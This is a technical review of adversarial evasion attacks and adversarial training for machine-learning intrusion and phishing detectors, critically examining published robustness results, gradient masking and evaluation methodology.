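A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps at a threshold. If a tree tests whether a connection sent more than 1,000 bytes, going from 500 bytes to 501 changes nothing. A random forest averages many trees and XGBoost adds them up, so their outputs are also step functions, with more and smaller steps. The gradient is zero between jumps, so FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the record unchanged.

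Some attacks estimate the slopes from the model's outputs. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, nudges one feature at a time by a small amount h and computes

slope of feature j ≈ (J(x with feature j raised by h) − J(x)) / h

If no tree threshold lies between the two values, the estimated slope is also zero. Square Attack tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that raise the loss, so it doesn't need slopes. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label and searches along the boundary where that label changes. Rajhans and Khawarey ran all three attacks on tree models and got these robustness indexes.

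| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
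| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, a tester who used only ZOO would have reported XGBoost as almost perfectly robust. Square Attack lowered its index from 0.980 to 0.362 with only 150 queries per record, while ZOO made 980 at each budget. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on this data. XGBoost also scores higher than the random forest under ZOO but lower under Square Attack, so which model looks better depends on the attack used.

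Rajhans and Khawarey advise reporting the index under the strongest attack. Counting a record as evaded if any attack succeeds on it would be stricter, because different attacks can succeed on different records.

Part of the gap may come from where the trees' thresholds fall. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is 1 and a tree sends every value below 1 to the left. Raising the feature slightly doesn't change the tree's output, and ZOO in this study probes only upwards, so it estimates a slope of zero. Lowering the feature slightly sends the record down the other branch, and a random search can find that change. The thresholds in the trained trees would show whether this happened.

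If Square Attack changed each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations, many of its successes depend on values such as 0.95 in a column that can only hold 0 or 1. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so rounding always undoes a change that small. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values, although they also mention some with a wide range. They don't require the altered values to be valid. The figure of 0.362 shows that ZOO missed something, but it may not be a good guide to phishing pages that someone could build.

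### Borrowing gradients from another model

A tester can take slopes from a substitute network instead of estimating them, as Rigaki and Elragal did in 2017 and Raj and colleagues did for their random forest. Mutua and colleagues assumed an insider who knows the features and can collect similar data but doesn't know the detector's algorithm.

In their results, accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to ε. XGBoost lost 2.3 points at ε = 0.001 and about ten times as much at ε = 0.45, a budget 450 times as large. Sharp thresholds close to real values could produce that pattern. Their random forest fell from 84.73% to 68.02% at the largest budget, a smaller loss than XGBoost's, but it started about ten points lower. They conclude that XGBoost may be more robust, but they don't name the differentiable model that supplied the gradients, so readers can't tell whether it resembled one target more than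 the other.

A transfer test is easier to interpret if the tester also reports how often the altered records fooled the substitute and how often the substitute and the target agreed on clean records. If the alterations failed even on the substitute, the attack was weak. If they fooled the substitute but random noise did as much damage to the target, the gradient contributed nothing to the damage on the target.

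### How much could chance explain?

A detection rate p measured on n records has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and 300 records, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends nearly six points either way. Rajhans and Khawarey used 300 records for most attacks on trees and 120 for HopSkipJump, where the interval at the same rate extends about nine points either way. The gap between 0.793 and 0.805 for the phishing forest is well within either margin.

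Using more records doesn't show how much the results change when the model is retrained, so Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds. XGBoost's index on the phishing data was on average 0.575 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, but the 0.618 reported from their main run is above the average.

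In their 2026 study, elShehaby and Matrawy give 95% confidence intervals across configurations with different budgets, depths and numbers of features. Those intervals describe how much results vary between configurations. Testing whether the same network would do as well after retraining requires repeated runs that change only the seed.

### Damage to the explanation

An attack can also change the reasons an analyst sees for an alert. Many tools use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, to show which ones raised the alarm. Rajhans and Khawarey measured the average change D(ε) in these contributions and defined an explainability stability index:

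ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) · ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

XGBoost scored 0.111 and the random forest 0.287 under the ZOO attack on the phishing data. XGBoost's explanations had therefore shifted even though its predictions had hardly changed.

Dividing by D(ε_max) removes the size of the change, so the index measures only how early the change happens. If the explanation drifts in a straight line, the index is 0.5 whatever the size of the drift. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scored better than the forest under Square Attack, 0.176 to 0.093, although its contributions moved by about ten times as much. That factor of ten isn't a fair comparison either, because SHAP expresses XGBoost's contributions in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities. An analyst would learn more from the share of alerts whose top few features changed.

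### When the gradient vanishes

Neural networks do have slopes, but a computer can round them to zero. When a two-class detector turns a score z into a probability p of "attack", every slope of the loss on an attack record contains the factor 1 − p. That factor is never zero in exact arithmetic, but in the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, p rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17. Every slope is then zero, so FGSM does not change the record.

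The seven-column detector from earlier gives its attack record a score of 0.50. Multiplying all its weights and its bias by 40 raises the score to 20. The new detector labels every possible record as the old one did, so it is no harder to evade, but FGSM can no longer alter this record. A tester who looked only at the success rate would conclude that larger weights are a defence. Networks that separate their training data almost perfectly, as many intrusion detectors do, can reach this state as longer training keeps raising their scores.

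The repair is to take the gradient of the score instead of the loss:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓz)

With two classes, this is the same step that FGSM would take in exact arithmetic, because 1 − p is positive and doesn't change the gradient's sign. With more classes, the tester can reduce the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score. Computing in 64-bit numbers also helps, but only up to a score of about 37.

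This kind of failure is called gradient masking. The model's gradient no longer shows an attacker how to alter a record, but altered records that would fool the model still exist. elShehaby and Matrawy use the term in their 2026 study to explain why networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, resisted gradient attacks better than networks with smoother units. They count this resistance as a benefit of the design. If masking is the cause, though, it undermines their result, because an attack that doesn't need the gradient might succeed just as often on either type of network.

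Their explanation may also be wrong. A ReLU unit blocks the gradient only when its input is negative, and otherwise passes it on in full. With 64 units in the first layer, some will usually be active, so the input gradient is rarely zero everywhere.

Two further runs would help separate gradient masking from real robustness. The tester can craft alterations on a network with smooth units and test them on the ReLU network, and can run a random search on both. If either method fools the ReLU network more often than the attack using its own gradients, the low success rate was a failure of the attack. Min-max scaled data also allow a check without a second model. At ε = 1, an attack can change any numerical feature to any value in its range, so success should approach 100% if all features are free to move. A gradient attack that levels off far below that is missing evasions that exist.

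## Training the classifier on altered records

The usual remedy for a detector that proves weak is adversarial training, which trains it on altered records that keep their original labels. The procedure with FGSM and a neural network is as follows.

1. Take a batch of training records.
2. Compute the gradient with the network's current parameters and alter the records with FGSM.
3. Keep each record's label, so that an altered attack still counts as an attack.
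4. Mix the altered records with clean ones and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on both.
5. Repeat with the next batch, using the updated network to compute new alterations.

In symbols, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted alterations δ. FGSM estimates the inner maximum with a single step, which keeps the cost down.

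For the seven-column detector, the unclipped step at ε = 0.1 raises the loss on the example record from 0.47 to 1.21. Larger weights make this increase larger, so training on altered records shrinks the weight on any column that separates attacks from normal traffic by less than the step can remove.

### Fresh records and a fixed batch

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish adversarial training from adversarial retraining. In retraining, the tester makes altered copies of the training records once, adds them to the training set, and trains the model again. This also works for decision trees, and it avoids the continuous attacks used in adversarial training, which by their estimate take 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training.

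The drawback is that the altered records target the old model. If a linear model has weights w before retraining and v afterwards, the old alterations lower the new model's score for an attack by

ε · Σ vⱼ · sign(wⱼ)

while a fresh FGSM attack lowers it by ε · Σ |vⱼ|. The old alterations can never do more damage than the fresh ones, and they do less whenever a weight has changed sign. A test on old altered records can therefore make the new model look more robust than it is.

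Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023), in *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods*, tested retraining on CICIDS-2017, an intrusion data set. FGSM with ε = 0.003 cut their network's accuracy from 98.54% to 57.59%, and retraining brought it back to 98.7%. But they measured this recovery on records altered using the original network's gradients. Their pseudocode passes the same list of altered records to both training and evaluation, so the 98.7% may only show that the network had learned those records. A proper test would have required a new attack on the retrained network.

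Altered records can also reveal their labels. Suppose a 1 in some yes-or-no column counts towards "attack" in a linear model. With ε = 0.1, FGSM turns a 1 into 0.9 in attack records and a 0 into 0.1 in normal ones, while clipping keeps the 0s in attack records and the 1s in normal ones unchanged. A network that trains on these records can learn that 0.9 means "attack" and 0.1 means "normal". It will then classify altered records very well without getting any better at recognising attacks. Restoring the values to 0 or 1 before training removes this clue.

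### Gains and costs

Rajhans and Khawarey added FGSM records with ε = 0.05 to the training data of their neural networks, at a ratio of 20%. This raised their robustness index, which averages accuracy over budgets up to 0.30, by about 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered clean accuracy by 2% to 4%. On the phishing data, a gain of 0.12 would raise the index under FGSM from 0.61 to 0.73, so the network would still misclassify about a quarter of the records, averaged over those budgets.

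Whether the loss of accuracy on clean records is acceptable depends on which ones the network now gets wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. If the false-alarm rate rises by two percentage points, a site with a million normal connections a day gets 20,000 more false alarms a day. If the network misses a few more attacks instead, the analysts' workload stays the same but the site is less safe.

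FGSM can't generate altered records for tree-based models, so Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with ε = 0.3. They added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set and retrained each model once.

| Data | Model | Change in index under Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | XGBoost | +0.383 |
| Phishing | random forest | −0.049 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | +0.075 |
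| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | +0.156 |

XGBoost's index on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost also improved under the two attacks that hadn't supplied training records, by 0.045 and 0.081. The forest's gain on UNSW-NB15 is of limited use because its accuracy at ε = 0.3 was still only 7%.

Rajhans and Khawarey think a budget of 0.3 was too aggressive for the phishing forest, which was already fairly robust. Chance may also have contributed to the reported loss. The forest's index before retraining was 0.769 in this comparison and 0.793 in the study's main results, a difference half as large as that loss.

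They attribute XGBoost's large gain on the phishing data to a smoother division of the feature space. A simpler explanation is that some thresholds may have been right next to one of the two values of a yes-or-no input, and training on records with fractional values moved them towards the middle of the gap, where small changes no longer cross them. If so, rounding yes-or-no inputs before classification would give much of the same protection without retraining, and the gain would be little evidence of protection against changes that a phishing page could really make.

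### Does training on impossible records help against possible ones?

Fractional yes-or-no values can be useful in training, even though no real record contains them. In the seven-column detector, FGSM training with login flags of 0.1 pushes down the flag's weight. If the weight halves, so does the effect of a real change from 0 to 1. A deep network or a tree can instead become insensitive to fractional changes while responding as strongly as before to a whole change, in which case training protects it only against records that can't occur.

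The login flag and the three protocol columns account for a third of the detector's total absolute weight, so a third of the pressure to shrink weights comes from changes that no attacker can make. The drawback is that some of this pressure may fall on columns that help to identify attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks on text, botnet traffic and malware. They did so because the realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. They trained models on unrealistic examples, attacked them with realistic ones, and compared the results with those of models trained on realistic examples.

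For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, while the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD, which produced no records that obeyed the constraints. The realistic one was FENCE, which recomputes whole families of features. The table shows the share of realistic altered examples that each model classified correctly.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
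| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

Training on unrealistic examples fully protected the botnet detector but gave the text classifier only limited protection, even with four times as many misspelled sentences. It didn't protect the malware classifier against the realistic attack, which altered Windows program files without changing what they do.

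Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by the direction and length of the alterations. For malware, the unrealistic alterations pointed in different directions from the realistic ones and were much shorter. This fits the poor result, but the same measures don't explain why the results for text and botnets differed. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of alteration, which is 1 when they point the same way, was about 0.9 for both. The two kinds were also closer in length for text than for botnets. On Neris and Virut, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD, yet PGD training still worked.

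The features that the attacks changed may be a better clue. PGD altered every botnet feature it was allowed to, but most only slightly. It changed one feature much more than the rest, and FENCE also changed that feature most. If the original detectors relied too heavily on that feature, either kind of training could have corrected that. For text, the synonym attack produced more widely scattered examples than the misspellings, so training on misspellings left much of the vulnerable region uncovered.

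The botnet result is the most relevant to intrusion detection, but a detector that flags every connection would also score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked ordinary performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank botnet records above normal ones. PGD training hardly changed it. But if training raises every record's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same while false alarms increase. The false-alarm rate at the detector's working threshold would show whether this happened. Attacking the PGD-trained models with a gradient-free search would also help rule out gradient masking, which could make FENCE fail because it relies on gradients.

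### Adversarial training in TabularBench

*TabularBench* provides such a test, because its Constrained Adaptive Attack includes a genetic search. The benchmark compares ordinary and adversarial training for five network designs on five data sets. On the botnet data, adversarial training raised one network's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0%. The FENCE experiment used a much larger budget, so this result supports the botnet finding but does not confirm it at that larger budget.

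In the published figures, adversarial training improved robustness in 18 of the 25 combinations, left it unchanged in two, and reduced it in five, although the accompanying text reports an improvement in all cases. The gains were largest on phishing addresses, where all five networks improved and one rose from 11.0% to 91.8%. The worst decline was on the loan requests, where one network fell from 53.6% to 12.1%.

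Training on altered records had reduced that network's accuracy on the critical class, the loans it should reject, from 66.4% to 15.6% on clean records, before any attack. Another design's accuracy on clean botnet records fell from 96.0% to 0.2%, so it missed almost all of them. Someone who compared only robust accuracy would attribute these failures to the attack, when training had caused them.

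Adversarial training can also produce the opposite failure, which is harder to spot because accuracy rises. On the intensive-care data, it raised one network's clean accuracy from 79.8% to 98.4%, while no other network exceeded 78%. This accuracy was measured only on patients who died, so the network could have reached it by predicting death for almost everyone. Precision, which the benchmark lists separately, would show whether it did.

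*TabularBench* also combines adversarial training with synthetic records. The simplest method, Cutmix, swaps half the features between two records of the same class. It was best in 7 of 20 combinations of data set and network, more often than elaborate generators. Some form of synthetic data improved on adversarial training alone in 16 of the 20, but no method was consistently best.

A plain FGSM test isn't a reliable way to choose among these defences. For networks with ordinary training, the benchmark showed no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to attacks that produce valid records. After adversarial training with synthetic data, the two rose together for three of the five designs. Comparing how well defences protect against valid altered records therefore requires including a constrained attack.

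### Overfitting to one step

A network can learn to withstand FGSM without becoming robust. Suppose a feature of an attack record is 0.50 and FGSM with ε = 0.1 always raises it to 0.60. Training teaches the network to classify the record correctly at 0.50 and 0.60, but it can still be wrong at 0.55 or 0.40. FGSM misses both errors because it always raises the feature by the full 0.1. Roshan and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial training strengthens a model along only a few directions of the gradient.

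The symptom is a detector that FGSM almost never fools but PGD or a random search fools easily. Training with PGD makes this less likely, since its small steps can stop anywhere in the ε-box, but each extra step requires computing another gradient. Varying ε from batch to batch takes less computation, but it doesn't help if the gradient points the wrong way.

Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020), in *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier*, reported that gradient-sign steps defeated a classifier that had already trained on adversarial examples. Here "adversarial examples" means records from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates attack records and a second learns to recognise them. The generator produces records that imitate the data, while FGSM alters each real record using the classifier's loss gradient.

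Piplai and colleagues' classifier detected 92% of attacks in the full data set. They then altered 1,000 attack records by taking 500 sign steps of 0.00005 towards "non-attack", which changed the classifier's label for 96% of them. The total change to any feature was at most 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the paper gives it as 0.0025. Blocking changes to the three most influential of the 26 features cut the success rate to 41%. The experiment is good evidence that including imitation attacks in the training data doesn't protect against gradient attacks, but it doesn't test adversarial training with FGSM.

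### Labels that become false

Adversarial training assumes that the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. If FGSM turns a flood of connections into ordinary traffic and the tester still labels it "attack", the detector learns to raise false alarms. Also, if an attack record and a normal record differ by no more than 2ε in every feature, altering each feature by at most ε in both records can make them identical. The training data may then contain the same record with both labels, and no classifier can get both right.

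Heavy-tailed columns make it likely that an altered record will no longer fit its label. With min-max scaling, even an ε of 0.1 can change source bytes by far more than the difference between most connections in NSL-KDD. Training at this ε therefore teaches the detector to ignore source bytes, even if they help it recognise attacks in real traffic. Using a separate ε for each feature or a logarithmic scale avoids this. For floods, the tester can also set a minimum connection count, so that training never labels a few connections as a flood.

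### Retraining without altered records

Retraining a detector on new traffic changes its gradients, which may weaken an attack prepared in advance. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on three days of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They retrained three detectors daily on a random sample of old and new traffic, with no altered records. All attacks used gradients from the first day. The table gives accuracy under FGSM.

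| Detector | Before the attack | Attack on the same day | After one retraining | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| convolutional network | 99.7% | 84.2% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

PGD and BIM gave similar recoveries. The fully connected network's detection rate under FGSM rose from 51.3% to 88.0% after one retraining. On the first day, the convolutional network still detected 99.5% of attacks, but false alarms reduced its precision to 76.2%.

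The complete recovery of the support vector machine is surprising. It is a linear model, so the old alterations shift its new score by ε · Σ vⱼ · sign(wⱼ), where w are the old weights and v the new ones. The alterations would lose their effect if many weights changed sign overnight, but that seems unlikely because the two training samples came partly from the same days. Comparing the two sets of weights would show whether this happened or something else, such as a change in preprocessing, weakened the attack.

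elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that constant retraining could make a carefully computed alteration little better than random noise. That holds only for an attacker with old gradients. They didn't attack the retrained models with fresh ones, and three days of one data set can't show how long the effect lasts. They also acknowledge that an update can make a previously safe record vulnerable, and that alterations made without gradients would probably work as well as before. An owner who runs an FGSM test has the current gradients every day, so daily retraining alone gives no reason to expect a better result.

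The experiment is a useful control for Roshan and colleagues' defence. Ordinary retraining restored most of the accuracy on old altered records, so the altered records they added to the training data may have contributed little to their recovery to 98.7%.
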